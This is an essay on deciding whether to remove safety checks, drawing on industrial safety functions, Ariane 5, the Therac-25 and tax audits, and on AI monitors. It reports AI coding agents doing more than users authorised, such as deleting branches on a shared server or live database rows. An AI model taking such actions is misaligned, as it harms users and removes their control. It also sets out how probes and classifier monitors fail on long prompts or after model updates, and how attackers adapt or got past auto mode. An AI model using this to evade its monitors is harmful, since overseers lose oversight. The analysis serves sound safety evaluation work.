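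Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* gives the example of a refinery heater with a function that protects against low fuel-gas pressure. The engineers assumed a demand about once every 30 years, based on experience and planned maintenance. At that rate, the chance of at least one demand in any five years is about 15%, so a single demand would be weak evidence against their estimate. The chance of two or more is only about 1%, so if that happened, the engineers should suspect that demands are more frequent than they assumed.

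The absence of demands is harder to interpret. If the reactor went 20 years without one, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the demand rate at 0.15 a year, 15 times the assumed rate of once a century. Even if the true rate were once a decade, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no demands in 20 years. The company therefore couldn't use those years to justify a much lower estimate.

The company also needs to count demands rather than shutdowns. A broken function doesn't shut anything down, so a log of its actions would be empty no matter how often the pressure reached a dangerous level. Pressure readings from a separate sensor would show how often the function was needed, including the times it failed.

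### Bypassing and decommissioning

Bypassing a function means disabling it temporarily while the plant keeps running, usually for testing or repair. The first edition of IEC 61511 requires procedures that specify any extra precautions, and training in when to use the bypass switches. According to Derbyshire, the second edition also requires companies to set a maximum time for each bypass and to provide compensating measures, such as having another device or a person perform the function.

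Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and has served on an American committee for the standard since 1994, explains on its podcast how a person might take over. A company that relies on this must tell the person which measurement to watch, when to act and what to do, and must check that there would be enough time. Marszal also says the 72 hours engineers often allow for repairs came from letting a device that fails on Friday evening wait for Monday's day shift.

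Even a short bypass can matter for a very reliable function. If the reactor's function normally fails 1% of the time, a 72-hour bypass each year without compensating measures would raise the failure rate to about 1.8%, and a month-long bypass would raise it to about 9%.

Before a company permanently removes a safety-instrumented system, the first edition requires it to:

1. set up a procedure for authorising and controlling the change
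2. identify the work and the hazards it might affect
3. analyse the effect on safety and update the hazard and risk assessment
4. consider safety during the removal work and the effect on neighbouring units
5. use the results to decide which design and testing steps to repeat
6. obtain authorisation before starting.

The list sets no minimum number of demands or shutdowns, so a function that has never acted gets the same review as one that acts every year. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* also tells inspectors to expect regular tests and controlled changes for functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, which fall below the standard's lowest integrity level.

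The review can still end in removal. Suppose the company redesigned the reactor's cooling so that it failed only once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10. The alarm and relief valve alone would keep the accident frequency at 1 in a million a year, and if that were the company's target, it could remove the function. But it would need good evidence for the new failure rate. If the cooling actually failed once in 100 years, the accident frequency without the function would be ten times the target. The company couldn't tell those rates apart from a few years without a failure at one plant, so it would need engineering analysis or records from many similar cooling systems.

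## Conditions that change after a check is removed

Removing a check on the basis of past results assumes that the conditions behind those results will last. For example, a company that removes a safety function because its cooling system has become more reliable is assuming that the cooling will stay reliable. A distribution shift can raise the number of harmful cases, the share of them that the remaining checks miss, or the share of those misses that the removed check would have caught. These factors multiply, so moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If harmful requests in the two-check example doubled and A's miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, B's unique catches would rise from 9 a month to 54. Without B, the pipeline would let through 60 harmful requests a month instead of 10.

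A check that did nothing for years can start to matter again, much as some yeast genes matter only under a particular stress. This has four main causes, and past logs are more useful for assessing some of them than others.

| Cause | Example | What past logs can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Users start sending much longer prompts | Kinds of input that are rare but growing | How the checks handle inputs nobody has sent yet |
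| A changed system around the check | A company updates the model that a check monitors | What happened after similar changes | Faults that arise only in the new combination |
| More capable models or users | A new model can do what the old one failed at | Past requests, which the team can rerun on the new model | Requests nobody made because the old model couldn't fulfil them |
| Opponents who adapt | Attackers learn that B has gone | What attackers did if they knew about an earlier outage | Attempts that B discouraged |

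A team usually knows when its own system is about to change and can test the new version first, but it gets no warning before users or attackers change their behavior. Changes can also make a check less useful, for instance if a new model refuses most of the requests that B used to block.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because its guidance software lacked a protection that its predecessor, Ariane 4, had never needed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements and ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4.

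One part of that software converted numbers from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format that can't go above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. Engineers could protect a conversion with extra code, but the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity.

The engineers analysed every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed each either was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check how the unprotected variables would behave.

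The protection was left out rather than removed, but the reasoning was the same as in many removals, that it would use scarce capacity and never be triggered. This was correct on Ariane 4, where horizontal velocity couldn't build up enough while this software was running to push the variable past its limit. An ablation on Ariane 4 would have shown that the protection made no difference to any flight. Further flights would have lowered the upper bound on the failure rate for Ariane 4 but would have been no evidence about a rocket with a different trajectory.

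Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. A second unit helps protect against random hardware faults, which the designers had in mind, but not against a mistake in software that both units run. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, which made the rocket veer and break apart.

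Engineers could have predicted this fault from Ariane 5's planned trajectory, but not from Ariane 4 logs. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the supplier didn't test against it. The project's simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test using simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault.

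The accident also supports removing code that is no longer needed. The failed conversion was in software that aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this software kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the team could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The Ariane programme had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Switching the alignment software off at lift-off would have prevented the accident too.

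The Board recommended doing that, and running no software in flight unless it was needed. It also told the project to identify the code's hidden assumptions about its input values, and to include trajectory data in specifications and tests. A team that removes or omits a safety check can similarly write down the condition that makes the check unnecessary. For Ariane 4, the condition was that the horizontal bias would stay within the 16-bit limit. If the team had written that down, anyone planning to reuse the software on another rocket could have checked whether it was still true.

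### AI monitors and unfamiliar inputs

AI monitors can fail in a similar way when inputs differ from their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They left long prompts out of the training data for most probes because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They also tested general-purpose Gemini models as judges.

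| Check | Attacks missed in short prompts | In very long prompts | In conversations with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| New probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The five checks' miss rates were within about 5 percentage points of each other on short prompts, but the best and worst differed by 96 points on very long prompts. A team that tested only short prompts might have kept the cheapest check and removed the rest.

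Suppose check A in the two-check example were the attention probe. It would miss about 10 of 100 harmful requests if all of them were short, but about 49 if half of them became very long.

A team that knows A is weak on long prompts could replace or retrain A instead of keeping B. The new probe, which scores short stretches of a prompt separately and uses the highest score, handled long prompts without having trained on them. An attention probe that did train on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them. The team could also keep B only for prompts longer than those it tested A on, since prompt length is easy to measure.

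The team would also need to count false alarms. Another new design missed none of the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Multi-turn conversations were still difficult for the probes, even though their training data included some. Kramár and colleagues tested only one type of misuse and warn that many of their results have large error bars, so the differences between the better checks may not hold elsewhere. The performance of the two older probes fell too far for these limitations to explain.

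Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that even recent frontier models used as monitors missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity as they did without it.

Longer sessions make some monitors worse but not others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, using a version of the task that they did well on when sessions were short. Two lost up to 39 percentage points on the longest sessions and ended up barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which two would fail, so a team whose logs contain only short sessions can't use them to choose a monitor for long ones.

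### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to physically stop the machine from operating in a dangerous state. On the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Some of the software came from the older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at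 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years when the first serious accident happened there in March 1986. The operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, corrected it quickly and started the treatment. The screen showed the correction, but the software had not applied it to all the machine's settings. The prescribed radiation dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the accident. A second patient received an overdose in the same way three weeks after the first, and also died.

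After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, looked for the same fault in the centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing a prescription coincided with the blown fuses and that the same software fault was responsible. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

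Those shutdowns were evidence of a fault in software that AECL relied on more heavily for safety in the Therac-25. Before Borger's investigation, they would have looked like a reason to remove the circuits, because they interrupted work several times a week and there was no sign that they had protected anybody. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared some routines.

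A check can therefore hide faults in the layer that is supposed to replace it. In the two-check example, the nine cases a month that only B catches are also failures by A. Before removing B, the team should find out why A missed each case, fix the cause, and see whether B's catches stop while B is still running. If they do, the argument for removing B is stronger. Activations caused by a fault in B itself, such as a bad sensor, are evidence of a problem with B rather than A.

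If check B runs before check A, A may have a clean record only because the cases B blocked never reached it. The team should therefore test A separately on those cases.

A period without such faults is weak evidence that they won't return. The Chicago centre could have gone months between classes without a blown fuse, and a trial without the protective circuits during that time might have shown no problems.

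The hardware was only part of the explanation. Leveson and Turner also criticise AECL's software engineering and its slow response to reports of injuries, and they warn against blaming any single cause. They reject the idea that extensive use in one machine makes software safe in another, though they don't object to software itself. They also advise designers to record the reasons for their decisions, so that nobody later undoes a safety measure without realising what it was for. After the 1987 recall, AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which may bring back the dependence on software that the hardware was meant to avoid.

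### Updating the model under a check

Whenever AI companies update a model, they change the system around the checks that monitor it. Probes are particularly vulnerable to updates because they read the model's internal activity, which an update can rearrange. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then retested the unmodified probes after routine changes to the models.

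The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful prompt) above a randomly chosen negative one. A fall of at least 0.05 counted as a big drop. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce computation, caused big drops in 1% to 3% of cases and never made a probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, caused big drops in 43% to 54% of cases and made probes unusable in about 14%.

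Large drops were also more common for some types of probe than others. They occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A team could use results like these to decide which checks to retest first. Duan also found that an adjustment requiring no newly labelled examples repaired all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test, though a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost performance.

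A probe can also start blocking more or fewer requests while its AUC barely changes, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the probe blocks a request. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

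In a pipeline with 10 million requests a month, that worst case would raise false alarms from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. A team that saw only the complaints might conclude that B had become useless and remove it. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where they reported trying it. The team should look for a recent update before removing a check because of a sudden rise in false alarms.

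*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that very small changes to the numbers that represent a text inside a model, about 2% of their overall size, reduced toxicity classifiers to near-chance performance. The classifiers' confidence scores stayed high, so monitoring those scores would not have revealed the failure. But the researchers simulated these changes, and most of the real updates that Duan tested did far less damage. The result is therefore stronger evidence that confidence scores are a poor way to detect a failed check than that an ordinary update will cause one.

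### More capable users and models

Users can become more capable without any change to the system. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, worked with the operator to reproduce the Therac-25 fault and found that it appeared only if somebody edited the prescription quickly. The operator had become faster at typing with practice. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an accident would put the upper bound on the risk at 0.6% per patient, which is poor reassurance about a fatal fault. That bound also assumes a constant risk, but the risk probably grew as operators gained experience.

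A more capable AI model can give attackers more useful help, which makes each miss more harmful. In the earlier cost comparison, B broke even when each miss would cost about $2,200. A stronger model could push the harm past that point even if B catches the same number of attacks.

The team can run stored harmful requests through the new model, in isolation, to see whether its answers have become more dangerous. This test misses requests that people will think of only once the model can fulfil them. A weaker model can also be more dangerous, as the replacement model was in the credentials experiment described at the start.

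### Deterrence

A check that people know about can deter them from trying what it would catch. These deterred attempts don't appear in the logs, so the check's catch count understates its effect.

Tax audits offer one of the best measurements, because some tax authorities choose a sample of people to audit at random. Their other audits mostly target people they already suspect, whose behaviour might have changed anyway. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) followed Americans after random audits and found that the extra tax they paid in later years came to at least three times what the audits had raised directly. A tax office that counted only the money raised directly would miss at least three-quarters of the audits' effect on the people audited.

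*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) found a smaller effect in Britain, using a random audit programme that covered more than 53,000 tax returns. Reported tax rose for five years after an audit, and this increase accounted for 60% to 65% of the total revenue. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed what they reported.

Both studies measure how an audit affects the person audited. They don't count the effect on people who report honestly because they might be audited, so the full deterrent effect could be larger. But the figures don't transfer to an AI filter, because taxpayers file under their own names every year and can face penalties, while an attacker may be able to open a new account within minutes.

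The American study also covers a partial removal, a 40% fall in the number of audits between the tax years 2010 and 2014. Boning and colleagues estimate that an additional audit brought in about as much revenue as an average one but cost less, because of economies of scale. Each audit cut therefore saved less than the average cost of an audit. The same can happen with a safety check if much of its cost is fixed. For example, a team that stops running a classifier on half its traffic still has to pay to maintain it for the other half.

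### Opponents who learn that a check has gone

Removing B may bring back attackers it had deterred, and they may also look for whatever A misses. The table uses invented numbers to show some possible effects on the two-check pipeline.

| What attackers do after B goes | Harmful requests a month | Share A misses | A's catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
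| Deterred attackers return | 400 | 10% | 360 | 40 |
| Attackers find A's weaknesses | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |

If the team replays old logs without B, it will predict 10 misses a month whichever row is true. A secret trial will probably give the same result, at least until attackers notice that requests are getting through.

The number of attacks A catches is a poor guide to what attackers are doing. If deterred attackers return, the number rises from 90 to 360, which is a useful warning. If attackers instead learn what A misses, it falls from 90 to 50, and the team might think attacks have become rarer even though misses have risen fivefold.

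Before the team removes B, testers who know it will be gone can look for weaknesses in A. Their results give some idea of how high A's miss rate could go, but not of how many attackers there will be. Accidental hazards, such as a failing pump, don't need this test because they don't adapt when a check is removed.

Deterrence is also an easy excuse for keeping a useless check, because B's logs are empty whether B deters everyone or nobody ever wanted to do what it blocks. The deterrence argument is credible only if people know or suspect that B exists and would lose something if caught, such as an account or a job. A hidden filter that blocks a request and lets the sender try again immediately probably deters very little.

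If those conditions hold, a team could test for deterrence by telling some randomly chosen groups of users about a check and not others, then comparing how many attempts each group makes. It should count attempts caught by any check, though some will escape all of them. The team might also find that running B on a random sample of cases deters nearly as many people at a lower cost. Tax authorities, for example, audit only a minority of returns. Sampling is more likely to work if being caught once has lasting consequences.

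### Detecting a shift after removal

A team can watch for changes that the old logs didn't contain. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a system that raises an alarm when the pattern of a classifier's scores changes. The system raised an alarm in all 800 tests in which the researchers altered the inputs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the change began, and the system raised no alarm on a matching set of unaltered inputs. False-alarm rates were 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier.

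This kind of monitoring shows that the inputs look different to the classifier, but not whether the classifier is missing more harmful ones. It would probably detect a change in most users' writing style, but it would be much less likely to detect a new type of attack in the two-check pipeline, where harmful requests make up only 0.001% of traffic in total. To find out whether the classifier misses such attacks, the team needs seeded tests that it updates with newly discovered attacks and repeats after each change to the model.

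The monitoring also needs scores, and a check that the team has switched off completely doesn't produce any. Shadow running would keep B's scores available, and the team could compare B's verdicts with A's on new kinds of input. This avoids the harm from B's false alarms but still uses compute to run B.

If the team instead stores B, it should decide in advance which changes would lead it to restore the check, such as prompts longer than any it has tested or a replacement for the underlying model. It can't assume B will still work. After a model update, a probe that was accurate when the team removed it might need a new threshold or retraining before the team could use it again.

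## Human approval prompts in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic replaced the permission prompt in Claude Code, a human check that almost never changed a decision, and ran a seeded test to compare people with the replacement. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

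Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. It also announced that new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions may run.

### What the approval rate leaves open

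Users who click without reading will approve almost everything, but so will careful users if almost every command is safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. A reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts, while one who never refused would approve 100%. In this example, most of the 3% of prompts that users refuse would be for safe commands that they refused for some other reason.

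Anthropic suspects that many users accept approval prompts by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to tell Claude no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than an approval prompt does, and they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they weren't reading them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The approval rate excludes those sessions, and a classifier would add a check to them rather than replace a human one.

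Anthropic had already cut the number of prompts by 84% with a sandbox, a restricted area in which Claude can run commands with few interruptions, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. The company had noticed that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, so they were still supervising it in a way that a count of refused prompts would not include.

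### A classifier with two stages

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action.

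A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it, which makes this an all-flag arrangement. Anthropic's March account gives error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full classifier.

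| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which Claude tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server.

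Removing the slower stage would have cut misses on these actions by more than half, but raised false alarms about twentyfold. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, keeping the slower stage would let through about one more dangerous action and prevent about 810 false alarms.

False alarms can also weaken safety, because after 20 blocks in a session Claude Code goes back to showing the user approval prompts, which people click through. The fast filter alone is stricter, so a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 when both stages are used.

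The 17% figure represents only about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The figure also doesn't allow a fair comparison with people, since some of the 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

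### The test with 1,053 people

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

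The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

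If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The approval prompts alone would have stopped 143.

The testers caught 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116) and 14.6% of those it caught (137 of 937). Their misses were therefore positively correlated with the classifier's, but only weakly (about 0.09). This correlation explains little of the result, because even if the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands. They added so little mainly because they approved most dangerous commands of every kind.

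The testers caught only six cases that the classifier missed, so in the long run such testers could catch anywhere from about 2% to 11% of its misses. Even at 11%, they would have added only 13 catches to the classifier's 937.

### Habituation to prompts

People often stop paying attention to a warning they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%. The classifier's catch rate didn't change with session length.

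Some of the fall may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. But the fall fits what the company had already noticed among its users.

Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have had little reason to care what it did. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but a check that catches only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands is still poor.

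### Limits of the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so they may have read the prompt less carefully than a programmer whose own database was at risk. But they knew that someone was assessing them, which would tend to make them more careful, and the setting seems unlikely to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

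The result is an average across testers, so it doesn't show how much a careful reviewer would catch. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would have raised the total from 937 to about 1,007, which would be a much stronger reason to keep both checks. The announcement doesn't report whether any group of testers came close to that rate.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it had a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping. An outside company ran the sessions, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. If those commands resembled the examples Anthropic's engineers had in mind when they wrote the classifier's rules, the test would overstate how well the classifier works.

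Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the comparison.

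The grading could also favour auto mode if the grading model missed the same problems as the classifier. The production figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the seeded test, where both checks judged the same commands.

### Tests by outsiders

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Among the 253 state-changing actions they examined, auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped. They contrast this with Anthropic's 17%, which they describe as a figure for production traffic, though it came from the 52 selected actions.

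Many of the misses were actions the classifier never evaluated. In 36.8% of cases, Claude made the change by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Of the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These tasks were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Ji and colleagues measured auto mode rather than people, so their results don't show that users would have done better. But they reveal a gap in the comparison with 1,053 testers, which covered only commands. Manual approval also applies to most file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic leaves these edits out on the grounds that programmers can inspect and undo them later through version control, the software that records every change to a project.

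Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic by trying 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if each scenario counts as one trial.

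That test also shows little about what the classifier contributes. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to stop. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could adapt to auto mode.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Less than two weeks after the new default took effect, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

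### What Anthropic kept

For typical users, the seeded test is a good reason to replace the prompt with the classifier, but not to remove the prompt without a replacement, which would have let through the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused. The 97% approval rate would have seemed to justify either change equally well.

Anthropic also kept manual approval as a fallback. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again. Users can return to manual approval at any time with a keyboard shortcut, make it their default, or write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

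Auto mode is stricter than manual approval in one respect. It suspends users' broadest automatic approval rules, such as those that let any Python program run, so the classifier can review commands that used to run without review.

The fallback's weakness is that a user can approve an action that the classifier would block. If users had the final say on every block and answered as the testers did, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier caught. They might pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several blocks, but the study didn't test this. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve the most serious categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

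An unattended run may have nobody to ask for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, if such a run reaches the limit on blocks, Claude keeps working without taking the blocked action.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. By a rough calculation, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users are no better than the testers at spotting danger, they would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the classifier missed. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 240 hours of work, which would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. That is far too much to protect a scratch file but could be worth it for a company's main database. A careful reviewer who looked only at changes to that database would probably catch more with much less effort.

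Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on 24 March and general availability on 10 July. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. It has since become the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, if the software is up to date and the model supports it. The main exception is organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their sessions still start with manual approval.

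On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The published test results cover only Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. People who can't read a shell command would probably be even worse at judging whether to approve one, but the classifier's 89% catch rate may not hold for the different actions Claude takes in those apps.

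## Removing alerts and classifiers in machine-learning pipelines

Anthropic tested its approval prompt against a replacement before changing the default. Most software teams remove safeguards with much less evidence, and are often right to. They most readily remove alerts, which are rules that notify an engineer when a measurement, such as the number of failed requests, looks wrong.

### Google's advice on rarely used alerts

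*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, advises that "alerting configuration that is rarely exercised", which for some teams means less than once a quarter, "should be up for removal". This rule of thumb only identifies candidates, and someone still has to decide whether to remove each alert.

One reason to remove alerts is that they make monitoring more complex. Teams add alerts at many thresholds, then code to diagnose possible causes, then a dashboard for each cause, until the monitoring is fragile and hard to change. On a Google team of 10 to 12 engineers, one or two typically spend most of their time on monitoring. The other reason is that pages interrupt engineers' work or sleep, and engineers who get too many start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

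The second reason supports removing noisy alerts but not alerts that never fire, since those wake nobody up. In the chapter's example, engineers on Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, received so many emails and pages about slow performance that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the emails, temporarily relaxed its performance target and used the time it saved to fix the underlying faults. Google considers this a success but gives no count of missed problems before and after the change.

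Machine-learning teams have the same problem. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, found that false alarms led engineers to ignore or silence alerts, which could hide a real drop in a model's performance. Noise is still a common complaint, and *SRE Best Practices for Production Alerting* (Vinnakota, 2026) advises engineers on reducing it. The once-a-quarter figure comes from the original edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, and a completely rewritten edition describes how the company's practice has changed in the decade since.

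How much a silent quarter shows depends on how often the problem occurs.

| Average frequency of the problem | Chance of a quarter without it |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% |
| Once a year | 78% |
| Once in ten years | 98% |
| Once a century | 99.8% |

If an alert doesn't fire for a quarter, that is good evidence that a monthly problem has gone away, but almost no evidence that a much rarer one has. Under a rule that allowed removal after a quarter without alerts, a reactor safety function that the plant needs once a century would qualify for removal in nearly every quarter.

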